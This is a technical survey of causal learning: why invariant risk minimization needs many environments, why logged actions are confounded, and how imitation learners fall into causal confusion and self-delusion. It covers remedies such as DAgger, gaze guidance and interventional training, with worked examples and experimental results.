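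Invariant Risk Minimization (Arjovsky et al.) proposed a way for a network to find stable, causal features without anyone naming them first. The paper's guarantee covers only linear features, and it could not prove a similar result for nonlinear ones. The guarantee also requires a number of environments that grows in proportion to the number of parameters in the map that produces the features, though two were often enough in the paper's experiments.

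A small example shows why two environments can be too few. Let Y be 1 for cows and -1 for camels, and suppose two features of the background, greenness and cloudiness, have no stable connection to the animal. In the first environment, greenness averages Y and cloudiness averages 3Y. In the second, greenness averages 3Y and cloudiness averages Y. The random variation around these averages is the same in every environment.

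Each feature is unstable on its own, but their sum averages 4Y in both environments. A predictor that uses the sum passes the invariance test and has a smaller training error than one that ignores the background. In a new environment where both features average -2Y, the sum averages -4Y, so the predictor chooses the wrong animal. A third training environment in which both average 3Y would have exposed the problem, because the sum would average 6Y there.

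*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) proves a general version. With linear features, the method is guaranteed to discard all unstable features once the training environments outnumber them. With fewer environments, the paper constructs a predictor that uses unstable features, passes the test, and has a lower training error than the best truly invariant predictor. The method then selects the wrong predictor, and more data from the same environments don't help. Photographs may have thousands of unstable features, so the method could need thousands of training environments.

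*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) shows that the practical version of invariant risk minimization, in which the second part of the network is linear, can miss the truly invariant predictor even with infinitely many environments and unlimited data from each. These results don't rule out looking for invariance, but low training error together with a small penalty is poor evidence that a network has found causes.

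### When the causal variables are unknown

A camera records pixels, but the variables that cause them, such as the positions of objects, are hidden. In causal representation learning, researchers try to recover both these variables and the graph that connects them. They usually assume that an unknown function turns the hidden variables into the data.

Passive data are not enough here, even when the hidden variables don't affect each other. Suppose there are two independent hidden variables, each normally distributed with variance 1. Their sum and their difference, each divided by √2, are also independent and normally distributed with variance 1. A learner that sees only the resulting images cannot tell which pair produced them.

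An intervention can distinguish the two pairs. If someone fixes the first hidden variable, the second stays as it was, but the sum and the difference both change and become perfectly correlated. A learner that knows each intervention affects only one variable can then reject the sum and the difference as the hidden variables.

A 2024 theorem by Burak Varıcı and colleagues, summarized in *Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift* (2025), extends this to any smooth, invertible function from the hidden variables to the data, without restricting the form of the causal relationships. The learner needs one dataset without interventions and two more for each hidden variable, so ten hidden variables require 21 datasets. In each of a variable's two datasets, a different intervention cuts the variable off from its causes and gives it a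 new distribution. The learner doesn't need to know which two datasets involve interventions on the same variable.

Unlimited samples then determine the hidden graph and variables, except for two ambiguities that *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) describes. The variables may come in any order, and each may be transformed by an unknown invertible function. For example, the learner's third variable might be the cube of a ball's height. The learner could still predict what happens when that variable changes, but someone would have to work out that it represents the ball's height. Under weaker conditions, a learner may recover only blocks of variables, such as a ball's height and sideways position mixed together.

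The ambiguity is smaller if the data are a linear mixture of the hidden variables. According to *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations* (2026), only the order of the variables and a scaling factor for each then remain unknown, and these cannot be determined without further assumptions.

Two results from 2026 relax the requirements on interventions. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) allows interventions to affect several variables at once and to change a mechanism without cutting a variable off from its causes, but the mechanisms must change sufficiently from one environment to another. In *Beyond identifiability*, Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026) prove that the number of interventions needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of hidden variables. Their guarantee holds for finite samples, whereas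 most earlier theory assumed unlimited data, and it doesn't require the intervention targets to be known or carefully chosen. It recovers a mixing matrix, so it applies to linear mixtures and not to data such as photographs.

All of these results require data sorted by environment, and most also require the data to fully reveal the hidden variables. An image of a ball behind a cup violates the second requirement because it doesn't show where the ball is.

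### Why logged actions are not interventions

Records of what someone did and what happened next aren't experimental data if something outside the records influenced both the action and the result. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) illustrate this in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* with an artificial store. Each day the inventory is in state 0 or 1, the manager takes action 0 or 1, and the store makes a profit of 0 or 1.

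A hidden factor is present on 90 percent of days. When it is present, matching the state is profitable, but the manager takes the other action. When it is absent, the manager matches the state, but the other action would be profitable. The manager is therefore always wrong, and the store profits only on the 10 percent of days when a random price change reverses the outcome.

| Action | Average profit in the logs | Average profit if an agent chooses it |
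|---|---|---|
| Matches the state | 0.10 | 0.82 |
| Differs from the state | 0.10 | 0.18 |

An agent that cannot see the hidden factor should always match the state. This is profitable if the factor is present and the price doesn't change, or if the factor is absent and the price changes, so the average daily profit is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If each day's profit counts for 10 percent less than the previous day's, matching the state is worth 8.2 in total, compared with 1 for the manager's behavior.

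In the logs, the choice of action appears to make no difference, so a learner that relied on them would have no reason to avoid the policy that earns 0.18. The logs are also misleading about how the inventory changes. When action 0 is taken in state 0, state 1 follows in 10 percent of logged cases, but in 82 percent of cases where an agent chooses the action itself.

A standard check wouldn't catch the problem. It tests whether the next state and the profit depend on the past only through the current state and action, which is true both in the logs and in the data from an agent that acts. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee prove that for every environment of this kind there is another with the same logged transition probabilities and average rewards, but in which actions have different effects.

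Logs can even make the worse choice look better, as with the drug that appeared beneficial because mostly resistant patients got it. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee also describe a clinic whose records omit age. The better of its two treatments has a logged recovery rate of zero because physicians give it only to patients too old to recover with either.

Causal effects can be learned from logs if the recorded history contains everything that influenced the choice of action, apart from independent chance. This assumption is called no unmeasured confounders. Suppose doctors look only at a patient's recorded age group, and give a drug to 80 percent of older patients and 20 percent of younger ones. To estimate what would happen if everyone got the drug, we can count each treated older patient 1/0.8 = 1.25 times and each treated younger patient 1/0.2 = 5 times, so that the treated patients represent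 the whole population. This works only if some patients in each age group got the drug, because weighting can't replace cases that never occurred.

### Learning from one's own actions

An agent that chooses its own actions doesn't need to assume that there are no unmeasured confounders. Its policy replaces the manager's rule, so the hidden factor no longer influences the action, although it still influences the profit. If the agent tries both actions in both states often enough, its average profits approach 0.82 and 0.18, even if it doesn't know that the hidden factor exists.

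An agent that learns by experimenting learns only the effects of its own actions, so a health program that can only send leaflets may not find out whether exercise improves sleep. Trying every action can also be expensive or dangerous, so hospitals keep records of treatments instead of assigning them all at random.

Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee also prove a converse to their result about logs. The effects of an agent's own actions don't determine what the agent would see if it watched someone else act in the same environment. An agent that knew the effects of all its actions in the store still couldn't predict the manager's logs, because they also depend on what the manager responds to.

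Whether data count as experimental depends on who is learning from them. A robot that chooses its actions using a camera and a microphone can learn their effects from its own records. If its owner deletes the sound and gives the remaining records to a second robot, the actions may be confounded for that robot, because something the first robot heard may have influenced both what it did and what happened next.

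## Why do imitators learn correlates of an expert's actions?

An imitator learns a task from records of what an expert observed and did. The simplest method is behavioral cloning, which trains a network to predict the expert's action from the observation. The method is popular because nobody has to write a reward function or, for driving, let an untrained system experiment on real roads.

Researchers usually test the network by measuring how well it predicts the expert's actions in recordings it hasn't trained on. But a network can do very well on this test and still drive badly. In the recordings, the expert's actions affect what the camera captures next. When the network drives, its own actions affect this instead, and some of the patterns in the recordings disappear.

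### The brake light

De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate the problem with two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. One gets images of the windshield and the dashboard, where a light comes on when the driver brakes. The other gets the same images with the dashboard covered. Both have low training error, but only the network without the light drives well. The other has learned to brake when the light is on. This is causal confusion, in which an imitator relies on something that accompanies the expert's actions but does not cause them.

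Suppose the driver brakes whenever a pedestrian is in the road, which is half the time. Each stretch of braking or driving lasts 50 video frames, and the brake light in each frame shows whether the driver was braking one frame earlier. The rule "brake if the light is on" matches the driver in 98 percent of frames, because it is wrong only in the first frame of each stretch. A network that predicts braking from the road and is right in 97 percent of frames matches the driver less often, so training selects the rule based on the light. But a car that follows this rule starts with the light off, so it never brakes.

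The light is a spurious correlate of braking, meaning it predicts the driver's action through a link that some intervention would break. If someone switched the light on by hand, the driver would keep driving, but the network that relies on the light would brake. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine prove that, assuming faithfulness, a learner that correctly predicts the expert's response to every intervention on the observations must have the right graph of what the expert reacts to. This resembles the theorems about competence, but the graph describes the expert's decisions rather than the environment.

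### Adding the previous action

De Haan and colleagues tested the idea on two simulated control tasks, MountainCar (driving a weak car up a hill) and Hopper (a one-legged robot), and on the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In one condition, the imitator also received the expert's previous action, either as an extra input or as a number drawn on the screen. In the other, random noise replaced the action in the extra input, or the screen had no number.

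All the imitators predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on new recordings. Without the cue, their scores approached the expert's as the number of demonstrations grew, while imitators given the cue needed many more demonstrations to do equally well, or never did. In Pong, the cue made predictions on the recordings more accurate but lowered the score in play.

Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison in *GABRIL*, using 15 Atari games with human experts. The marker for the previous action lowered the cloned policy's average score in every game, by about a quarter in the median game. The score fell from 8,646 to 3,597 in Qbert but hardly changed in Freeway.

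The cue can also occur naturally. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment by Dequan Wang and colleagues on driving in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A network that saw the car's recent path predicted the recorded actions better than one that didn't. But it drove only about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions.

### Choosing among candidate graphs

To fix the problem, de Haan and colleagues try to find out which inputs cause the expert's actions. Each input either is a cause or isn't, so n inputs allow 2ⁿ causal graphs. MountainCar has three inputs (the car's position, its velocity and the previous action, which they added), so there are eight possible graphs.

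Statistical tests on the recordings can't identify which inputs the expert reacts to. The previous action carries 0.65 bits of information about the current action, more than one of the two true causes does. But the previous state and action almost determine the current state, so once a test takes them into account, none of the three inputs adds more than 0.03 bits. A standard algorithm would conclude that the expert reacts to nothing. Such violations of faithfulness are common in control tasks because much of what happens next is predictable from the past.

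De Haan and colleagues instead train one network to imitate the expert under all the graphs. In each training example, they hide a random subset of the inputs and tell the network which ones it can see. The trained network then contains a policy for every graph, and there are two ways to choose among them:

- In trial runs, the learner tries out different policies and records only the total reward of each run. A regression then estimates how much each input helps or hurts.
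- With expert queries, the learner collects situations in which the candidate policies disagree most and asks the expert what to do there. It keeps the graph whose policy best matches the answers.

Both methods found the correct graph in MountainCar and Hopper. Trial runs needed only tens of attempts to approach the scores of imitators without the cue. For the Atari games, another network first compressed each screen into 30 or 50 numbers. Trial runs removed all of the cue's effect in Pong and UpNDown and part of it in Enduro, but expert queries didn't help.

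The method works best if each input describes only one thing. When de Haan and colleagues mixed the three MountainCar inputs by rotating them, the reward fell from -137 to -145 with trial runs and from -140 to -165 with expert queries.

### Repeating the previous action

Imitators often need to see the past. A single video frame doesn't show how fast the car ahead is moving, but two frames do. Two frames may also reveal what the expert just did, and the imitator may learn to repeat it. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) call this the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. They expect it when an expert's consecutive actions are similar and the observations reveal the previous one. For example, a driver waiting at a red light brakes in every frame until the light turns green. An imitator that always repeats the last action would predict the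 driver's action correctly in all but one frame, but it would never drive off.

Wen and colleagues tested this in six simulated robot tasks, using inputs that gave joint positions but not speeds. They trained a small network to predict a policy's next action from its previous nine. If imitators copy themselves, their actions should be easier to predict than the expert's, and they were in all six tasks. The squared prediction error for Hopper was 0.0086 for the expert and 0.0011 for the imitator, and for a simulated humanoid it was 0.69 and 0.018. The imitator also tended to do worse in tasks where its actions were more predictable relative to the expert's. One imitator fell over because it kept repeating the same movement with its right knee, and some never started moving.

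As a remedy, Wen and colleagues train a second network to guess the previous action from the imitator's internal summary of the two frames, while the imitator learns to make that guess fail. Removing everything about the previous action would also remove much of what the imitator needs, since the current action is similar. The second network therefore sees the current action too, so that the imitator only has to remove whatever else the summary reveals about the previous one. The full method also limits how much information the summary can carry. These were the average rewards:

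| Task | Cloning, one frame | Cloning, two frames | Two frames with the remedy | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 1,086 | 1,780 |
| Walker2d | 363 | 592 | 1,296 | 2,428 |
| HalfCheetah | -38 | 820 | 1,250 | 1,336 |
| Ant | 1,300 | 1,750 | 2,150 | 2,348 |
| Reacher | -79 | -64 | -54 | -10 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 671 | 4,963 |

The second frame helped in five of the six tasks even without the remedy, so copying reduced the benefit of seeing the past but usually didn't eliminate it. In Hopper, a version with the second network but no limit on information was about ten times worse than plain cloning at predicting the expert's recorded actions, but it earned more than twice the reward.

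### The case for blaming feedback

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) argue in *Feedback in Imitation Learning* that these failures are not really about causation. In the experiments of de Haan and colleagues, the learner could observe everything that influenced the expert, so there was no hidden confounder. With unlimited data covering every situation and a network flexible enough to represent the expert's policy, cloning would find that policy.

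The braking example fits this argument. In 2 percent of the frames, the light doesn't match the driver's action, and in those frames the driver always responds to the road. These frames make the driver's rule identifiable from the recordings. Training favors the light only because the network can't judge the road perfectly.

Spencer and colleagues blame feedback, which turns a small error into a large one. Suppose a cloned policy makes a mistake in a fraction ε of the situations the expert encounters. One mistake can lead to a situation the expert never encountered, where the policy may get everything wrong from then on. Over T steps, the expected number of wrong actions can be as high as about T²ε. If ε is 0.001 and the task takes 200 steps, that limit is about 40, compared with 0.2 if mistakes didn't lead to further mistakes.

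What it takes to avoid this growth depends on two conditions, which define three regimes:

| Regime | Can the learner represent the expert's policy? | Does the expert visit every situation the learner reaches? | What is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Not required | More demonstrations |
| Goldilocks | No | Yes, at least occasionally | Recorded demonstrations and a simulator |
| Hard | No | No | An expert who answers questions during training |

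In the Goldilocks regime, a simulator shows which situations the learner reaches, so training can give more weight to the expert's recorded actions in those situations. In the braking example, a pedestrian appears with an unlit brake light in 1 percent of the expert's frames, but in half the frames from a car that never brakes. Each recorded example of this combination should therefore count 50 times, and examples with the light on shouldn't count at all. The rule based on the light is now wrong half the time, while the network that relies on the view of the road is still wrong about 3 percent of the time, so training favors that network.

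Spencer and colleagues also cloned experts on seven standard control tasks, using 25 demonstrations for each. The imitators came close to the expert in nearly all of them. In Hopper, for example, their average score was 3,258, compared with the expert's 3,554. Spencer and colleagues conclude that these tasks are too easy to show how errors compound. They also report reasonable results from rerunning experiments in which other researchers, including de Haan and colleagues, had found that cloning performed poorly. But the seven tasks appear to be the standard versions, without the previous action as an added cue, so the scores are little evidence of how much such a cue hurts.

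### Which predictions differ?

Both accounts predict that a network that relies on the brake light will drive badly, so bad driving doesn't show which account is right. Adding more demonstrations of the same kind could help distinguish them, because if Spencer and colleagues are right, enough data and a flexible enough network should remove the problem. In the experiments with the added cue, some imitators caught up as the number of demonstrations grew and others didn't. This result is compatible with either account, because the imitators that failed may have needed more data or a better network.

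Imitators can also fail without feedback. *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot arm that learns to pick up a cup from demonstrations in which the cup is always next to a bowl. If the bowl is always 10 centimeters to the left of the cup, "go to the cup" and "go 10 centimeters to the right of the bowl" both fit every demonstration. If someone later puts the bowl 30 centimeters to the left of the cup, a robot that follows the bowl misses the cup by 20 centimeters on its first attempt.

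The robot's own actions didn't move the bowl, so feedback can't explain this failure. More demonstrations of the same kind can't prevent it either, because the expert's rule can't be identified from them. Spencer and colleagues could still call it covariate shift, since the robot encounters a combination of positions that was missing from its training data. But that label doesn't explain why the robot chose the bowl, or how anyone could have known the choice was wrong.

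The feedback account explains the brake light example well but doesn't cover every case of causal confusion. Spencer and colleagues accept that imitation can fail even with unlimited data if the expert reacts to something the imitator can't observe.

### Asking the expert about the learner's mistakes

The best-known remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell proposed in 2011. The learner runs its current policy and records the situations it reaches. The expert then gives the right action for each situation. The learner adds these answers to the original demonstrations, trains again, and repeats.

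In the braking example, the car that relies on the brake light never brakes in the simulator. Half of its frames show a pedestrian and an unlit brake light, and the expert labels those frames "brake". If the new frames are combined with an equal number of original ones, the rule based on the light is wrong in 26 percent of the data. The light no longer predicts the expert's labels well because it now depends on what the learner did, and the expert labels each frame according to what is on the road.

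DAgger also limits how errors grow. Spencer and colleagues explain that if the learner errs in a fraction ε of the situations it reaches itself, the expected number of wrong actions over T steps is at most Tε. With 200 steps and an ε of 0.001, the limit is 0.2, compared with 40 for cloning.

DAgger takes up the expert's time. When de Haan and colleagues gave it the misleading cue, it needed hundreds of answers from the expert in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper to match an imitator that had never seen the cue. In the Walker2d task of Wen and colleagues, DAgger scored 701 after 100 queries and 2,170 after 1,000, close to the expert's 2,428. In the humanoid task, it scored only 812 after 500,000 queries, compared with the expert's 4,963. Human experts may also find it hard to say how they would steer a car that doesn't respond to them.

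Researchers can sometimes identify a misleading input without asking the expert anything. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) start each demonstration from a randomly chosen state. Nobody has acted yet, so a marker for the previous action can't depend on the starting state, whereas the inputs the expert uses do. Their algorithm hides any input that shows no such dependence. They prove that, under certain assumptions and with unlimited demonstrations, it never hides an input that the expert reacts to.

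In a pole-balancing task, the method did almost as well as hiding the marker by hand. The gap was larger in a task with a two-jointed arm, probably because the network that compressed the images didn't fully separate the marker from everything else.

### Recent remedies for robots

Causal confusion is still a practical problem in robotics. In *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025), a two-armed robot that had learned to pass a cube from one arm to the other did much worse after a mild change in its surroundings. Several recent methods use more information from people than a record of their actions.

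Where the expert looks is one source of information. Banayeeanzade and colleagues recorded players' eye movements and trained the imitator's image-processing layers to respond most strongly to the parts of the screen the player had looked at. Once trained, the imitator doesn't need an eye tracker. Compared with plain cloning, training with gaze data raised Atari scores by an average of 13 percent on normal screens and 27 percent on screens with the misleading marker. In Qbert with the marker, the score rose from 3,597 to 5,840, still far below the 8,646 that plain cloning achieved without the marker. In simulated driving, the gain was about 8 percent on both familiar and unfamiliar routes. They didn't test the method on a physical robot.

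People can also show a robot which objects matter. In Dai and colleagues' method, a teacher attaches small markers to the relevant objects and describes the task aloud during the demonstrations. The robot learns to find those objects and ignore the rest of the image, so it doesn't need the markers afterwards. Ten people taught a real robot arm to put a cup under a coffee machine. With seven minutes of teaching data for each method, the new method succeeded in over 77 percent of tests and plain cloning in about 40 percent, even though plain cloning received more demonstrations.

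The cup always started in the same place, yet the cloned policy failed to pick it up in 48 percent of tests. Some of the gain may therefore come from learning more precise movements, rather than from paying better attention to the machine's position and avoiding misleading correlates.

A third approach is to correct the robot while it works. In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) leave a large pretrained robot model unchanged and train a small network to add corrections to its movements. The small network learns from moments when a human operator takes over. Its target is the operator's action minus the action the large model would have taken.

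Guo and colleagues prove that giving the small network the large model's intended action as an input makes its task equivalent to cloning the operator from scratch. Suppose the large model's intended action is to move 5 millimeters to the right, and the operator moves 2 millimeters to the left. The small network's target is then a correction of 7 millimeters to the left. With the intended movement as an input, the network can cancel it, but must then predict the operator's whole movement by itself, and a few takeovers aren't enough to learn that.

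In a simulated task of placing a thermal pad, the large model succeeded 57.5 percent of the time. Corrections from a small network raised this to 95 percent, but the success rate was only 40 percent when the small network also received the large model's intended action. Guo and colleagues call this causal confusion. The theorem shows only that the small network may have to relearn the whole task, which is somewhat different from relying on a correlate such as a brake light.

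In another test, a real robot had to insert three kinds of plugs into sockets. Two hours of human corrections raised its success rate from 3 in 30 attempts (10 percent) to 16 in 30 (53.3 percent). With the same amount of human work, a version of DAgger in which the operator takes over when necessary reached 6 in 30 (20 percent). These samples are large enough to show a real improvement, but too small to measure its size precisely.

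### Does a remedy for one failure work for another?

Guo and colleagues write that each kind of causal confusion has so far needed its own fix, and that no one has shown that any of these fixes works for another kind. They describe DAgger as a general method, but one that takes a lot of resources.

The clearest direct test supports them. Wen and colleagues applied the candidate-graph method to their own tasks, where the misleading information was spread over many inputs instead of being a separate cue. It couldn't run on two tasks because they had too many inputs. In the other four, it scored lower than plain cloning with two frames (145 compared with 293 in Hopper, for example). Wen and colleagues suspect that it failed to separate the inputs properly. Their own remedy brought no significant improvement when the inputs were images.

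Gaze guidance helps an imitator ignore a marker in the corner of the screen because players don't look there. But Banayeeanzade and colleagues say they didn't design it for imitators that copy past actions. If an imitator can infer the previous action from how the ball moved between two frames, it can still copy that action while looking at the ball.

Most of these remedies depend on someone knowing which inputs are misleading or which ones matter. Wen and colleagues target the previous action, Guo and colleagues withhold the large model's intended action, and Dai and colleagues rely on the teacher to name the right objects. That knowledge doesn't carry over to a new task with a different misleading input.

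DAgger doesn't need such knowledge, because the learner's own mistakes produce the situations in which a misleading correlation fails. For example, when a car fails to brake for a pedestrian, its brake light stays off even though the pedestrian is there. But this works only for correlations that the learner's actions can disturb. A robot that reaches for a cup doesn't move the bowl, so however many questions the expert answers, the robot can't tell which of the two it should follow until someone moves the bowl.

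## When can a learner imitate an expert who sees more than it does?

The recordings in the brake light example contained everything the driver reacted to, but recordings often leave something out. A car that learns from cameras can't hear the horns that human drivers respond to, and a doctor may choose a treatment because of a remark that nobody wrote down. If the missing information also affects how well the action turns out, it is a hidden confounder, as in the store manager's logs. An imitator usually has no record of rewards either, so it can't check whether its actions work as well as the expert's.

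### The tail light that a drone can't see

*Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) considers learning to drive from drone footage of a highway. The drone records the cars' speeds and positions, but not the tail light that a driver can see on the car in front.

In their simplified version, the position (Z) and the tail light (L) are each 0 or 1, like two independent coin flips. The driver takes action 1 if Z and L are equal and action 0 if they differ. This is always right and earns a reward of 1.

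The recordings show action 1 half the time, whatever the value of Z. An imitator that sees only Z and chooses at random matches these frequencies exactly, but its action is right only half the time, so its average reward is 0.5. More recordings wouldn't help, and neither would any other rule based on Z, because the right action depends just as much on the light.

### A test for imitability

Zhang and colleagues define success as getting the same distribution of results as the expert. Given a causal graph and a list of inputs the imitator can use, the expert's performance is imitable if some method of computing a policy from the recordings succeeds in every causal model with that graph.

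Their test, the π-backdoor criterion, uses the graph with all arrows that leave the action deleted. The criterion is met if some set of the imitator's inputs makes the action and the result independent in that graph. The imitator should then copy how often the expert takes each action given those inputs. If no such set exists, the graph alone can't guarantee that imitation will work.

The tail light fails this test. After we delete the arrow from the action to the result, the path action ← light → result remains, and knowing the position doesn't block it. Suppose instead that the light is faulty and flashes at random, but the driver still reacts to it. The arrow from the light to the result disappears, and the position blocks every remaining path. The imitator can't predict when the driver will brake, but it can brake as often as the driver does at each position. Since the light carries no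 information about the danger, the imitator's results have the same distribution as the driver's.

An imitator can also succeed without observing something the expert reacts to, if its other inputs make up for it. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) gives the example of a driver who responds to a horn the learner can't hear. Whether the horn sounds depends on which cars are in front, behind and to the side, so a learner that sees all these cars can work out what the driver would do. Without side cameras, the learner's average reward falls from 1 to 0.5.

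| What the imitator can't observe | Path that stays open | Imitable? |
|---|---|---|
| Tail light that affects the result | Action ← light → result | No |
| Tail light that flashes at random | None | Yes |
| Horn | None | Yes |
| Horn and cars to the side | Action ← horn ← cars to the side → result | No |

Even when a graph fails the test, the probabilities in the recordings sometimes allow imitation. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, a hidden cause affects both the action and the result, and the expert succeeds 82 percent of the time. The action influences the result only through a recorded variable, so one can calculate that always taking action 0 would also succeed 82 percent of the time. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee describe an extension in which partial knowledge of the reward function can let the imitator outperform the expert.

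### When an extra input does harm

Suppose a driver brakes whenever the tail light ahead is on, which is half the time. The road is wet half the time, regardless of the light. The car skids if it brakes on a wet road, so it skids 25 percent of the time. A driver in the next lane brakes if the light is on or the road is wet. The recordings show what this neighbor does, but not the light or the state of the road.

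An imitator that ignores the neighbor and brakes at random half the time also skids 25 percent of the time. Another imitator copies how often the driver brakes given what the neighbor does, so it brakes two thirds of the time when the neighbor brakes and never otherwise. It still brakes half the time overall, but skids 33 percent of the time. The neighbor's braking is a collider, so an imitator that responds to it brakes more often when the road is wet.

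Zhang and colleagues tested a graph like this one, using highway data. They measured the distance between the imitator's and the expert's distributions of results, which is zero if the two are identical. The distance was 0.0018 for an imitator that ignored the neighboring car and 0.2937 for one that used every available input.

### Several decisions in a row

Kumor and colleagues extend the test to tasks with several actions, where checking each action separately isn't enough. In one example, the expert sees a coin flip that is hidden from the imitator and copies it as the first action. A recorded signal then shows whether a second hidden flip came out the same, and the expert copies that signal as the second action. The two actions together always fit the second flip, so the expert always succeeds. The imitator can't use the signal without knowing the first flip, so it succeeds only half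 the time.

The extended test works backward from the last action. It finds suitable inputs for that action, replaces the expert's rule for it with the imitator's, and then checks the previous action in the changed graph. An earlier action also passes if it no longer affects the result in the changed graph.

A later action can make up for an earlier one that the learner can't imitate. Suppose an expert driver picks a lane after hearing a traffic report, and the lane influences which exit the driver takes. The learner can't hear the report, but a sign before the exit gives the same information. If the lane matters only because it influences the exit, the learner can pick any lane and then choose the exit based on the sign.

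### What if the learner doesn't know the graph?

Both tests require knowing the causal graph, including which variables share hidden causes, but not the strength of any link. De Haan and colleagues could use trial runs or expert queries to choose among candidate graphs, but only because their imitators saw everything the expert reacted to.

Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, still assume that the graph is known. In their main example, a simulated ant-like robot has to cross a maze in the wind. The expert knows which way the robot is facing, but the imitator has only a compass that the wind disturbs. According to the graph, the imitator should ignore the compass. They compared imitators with and without the compass after the wind had changed, using plain cloning and IQ-Learn, a method that also practices in the simulator. These were the success rates:

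| Policy | Medium maze | Large maze |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 87.6% | 55.9% |
| Cloning, with compass | 0% | 0% |
| Cloning, without compass | 77.9% | 39.8% |
| IQ-Learn, with compass | 0% | 0% |
| IQ-Learn, without compass | 84.3% | 58.9% |

Before the wind changed, IQ-Learn did about equally well with and without the compass, so testing under the training conditions wouldn't have revealed the problem. When Tagor and colleagues reduced the disturbance to 15 percent of its original strength, IQ-Learn with the compass succeeded in 80.7 percent of attempts at the medium maze, but at 50 percent it failed every time. The experiment shows how valuable the graph is, but not how a learner could obtain it.

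Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, replace the task-specific graph with general assumptions about two kinds of hidden influence. One is information that only the expert sees, and the other is noise that neither the expert nor the imitator sees, such as a gust that moves both a drone and the pilot's hand. They remove the noise's influence with instrumental variables regression, using only the variation that comes from the earlier history of each recording. They also prove a limit on how far the imitator can fall short of the expert. The method depends on the history being unrelated to the current noise, which is itself a causal assumption.

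### The prize and the frog

An imitator that lacks the expert's information can also draw false conclusions from its own actions. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls this self-delusion and illustrates it with two boxes. One contains a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from recordings that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not how the expert knew.

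The model predicts perfectly. Before the expert acts, it gives each box a probability of one half. Once the expert opens box 1, the model correctly predicts a prize.

Now the model has to act. It picks a box at random, as the recorded frequencies suggest, and chooses box 1. If it treats this choice like one of the expert's, Bayes' rule gives

P(prize in box 1 given A = 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1,

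where A is the box opened. The model is now certain of the prize, and would have been equally certain if it had picked box 2.

The 1 and the 0 in the formula are the probabilities that the expert opens box 1 when the prize is in box 1 and when it is in box 2. The model chose without knowing where the prize was, so these probabilities don't apply to its choice. If we treat the choice as an intervention, they drop out:

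P(prize in box 1 given do(A = 1)) = ½.

The model should therefore expect a prize half the time. It can still learn from what it finds, since a frog in box 1 means the prize is in box 2.

This calculation requires knowing the causal order. If someone had hidden the prize in whichever box the player picked, the recordings would look the same, but opening either box would guarantee a prize.

### Models that trust their own output

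In longer tasks, self-delusion can lead a model to keep repeating a mistake. Ortega and colleagues simulated a choice among five slot machines. One machine pays out 75 percent of the time, and the others each pay out 25 percent of the time. The expert picks the best machine 60 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent.

Suppose an imitator tries machine 3 and wins nothing. The loss should cut the odds that machine 3 is the best to a third of what they were. But if the imitator treats its own choice as if the expert had made it, it also multiplies those odds by six, because an expert is six times as likely to pick a machine if it is the best. The odds therefore double after every loss. In one of three simulated runs, the imitator chose machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds, although it paid out only five times. Another run also settled on a wrong machine. When the imitator treated its choices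 as interventions, it ended up mostly choosing the best machine in all three runs.

A language model can make the same mistake, because it predicts each word from all the previous ones, including those it wrote itself. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that can't identify a research paper's author and guesses "Maxwell". People who name an author usually know who it is, so the model may treat its own guess as evidence and confidently maintain that Maxwell wrote the paper. Making the model bigger or training it on more text of the same kind doesn't solve the problem, because the prediction is correct for the people who wrote the training text. Ortega and colleagues expect little harm when the rest of the conversation reveals what the writer would have known.

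*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) shows how strongly a model's earlier text can influence its choices. The experiment interrupted a model's reasoning about a grid task and added a sentence saying that its second-favorite move was correct. When the model had given its preferred move a probability below 0.7, it always switched. Even when that probability was at least 0.95, it switched 62.5 percent of the time. This fits self-delusion but doesn't prove it, because earlier reasoning can contain the result of real work, which a model has good reason to rely on.

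### Training on one's own actions

Ortega and colleagues propose a procedure much like DAgger, in which the learner acts and an expert who knows the hidden facts names the right action. In the box game, the learner might open box 1 and find a frog while the expert says "box 2". The learner would then learn that its own choice carries no information about the prize.

DAgger has a different purpose, though. If an imitator can predict the expert's actions exactly, DAgger has little left to correct, but self-delusion remains.

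Recordings alone generally can't replace this procedure. A recording of the expert opening box 2 doesn't show what would have happened if the learner had opened box 1 in that episode. A recording of the expert opening box 1 in another episode doesn't help, because the prize was in box 1 that time.

Douglas and colleagues show that feedback from the environment can correct the delusion without an expert. In the box game, a model that trains on its own attempts finds a frog half the time and learns to expect that rate. If half its training data still came from the expert and nothing distinguished the two sources, it would expect a prize 75 percent of the time. The model needs this feedback, because training on its own text without finding out whether the text was right only confirms its errors.

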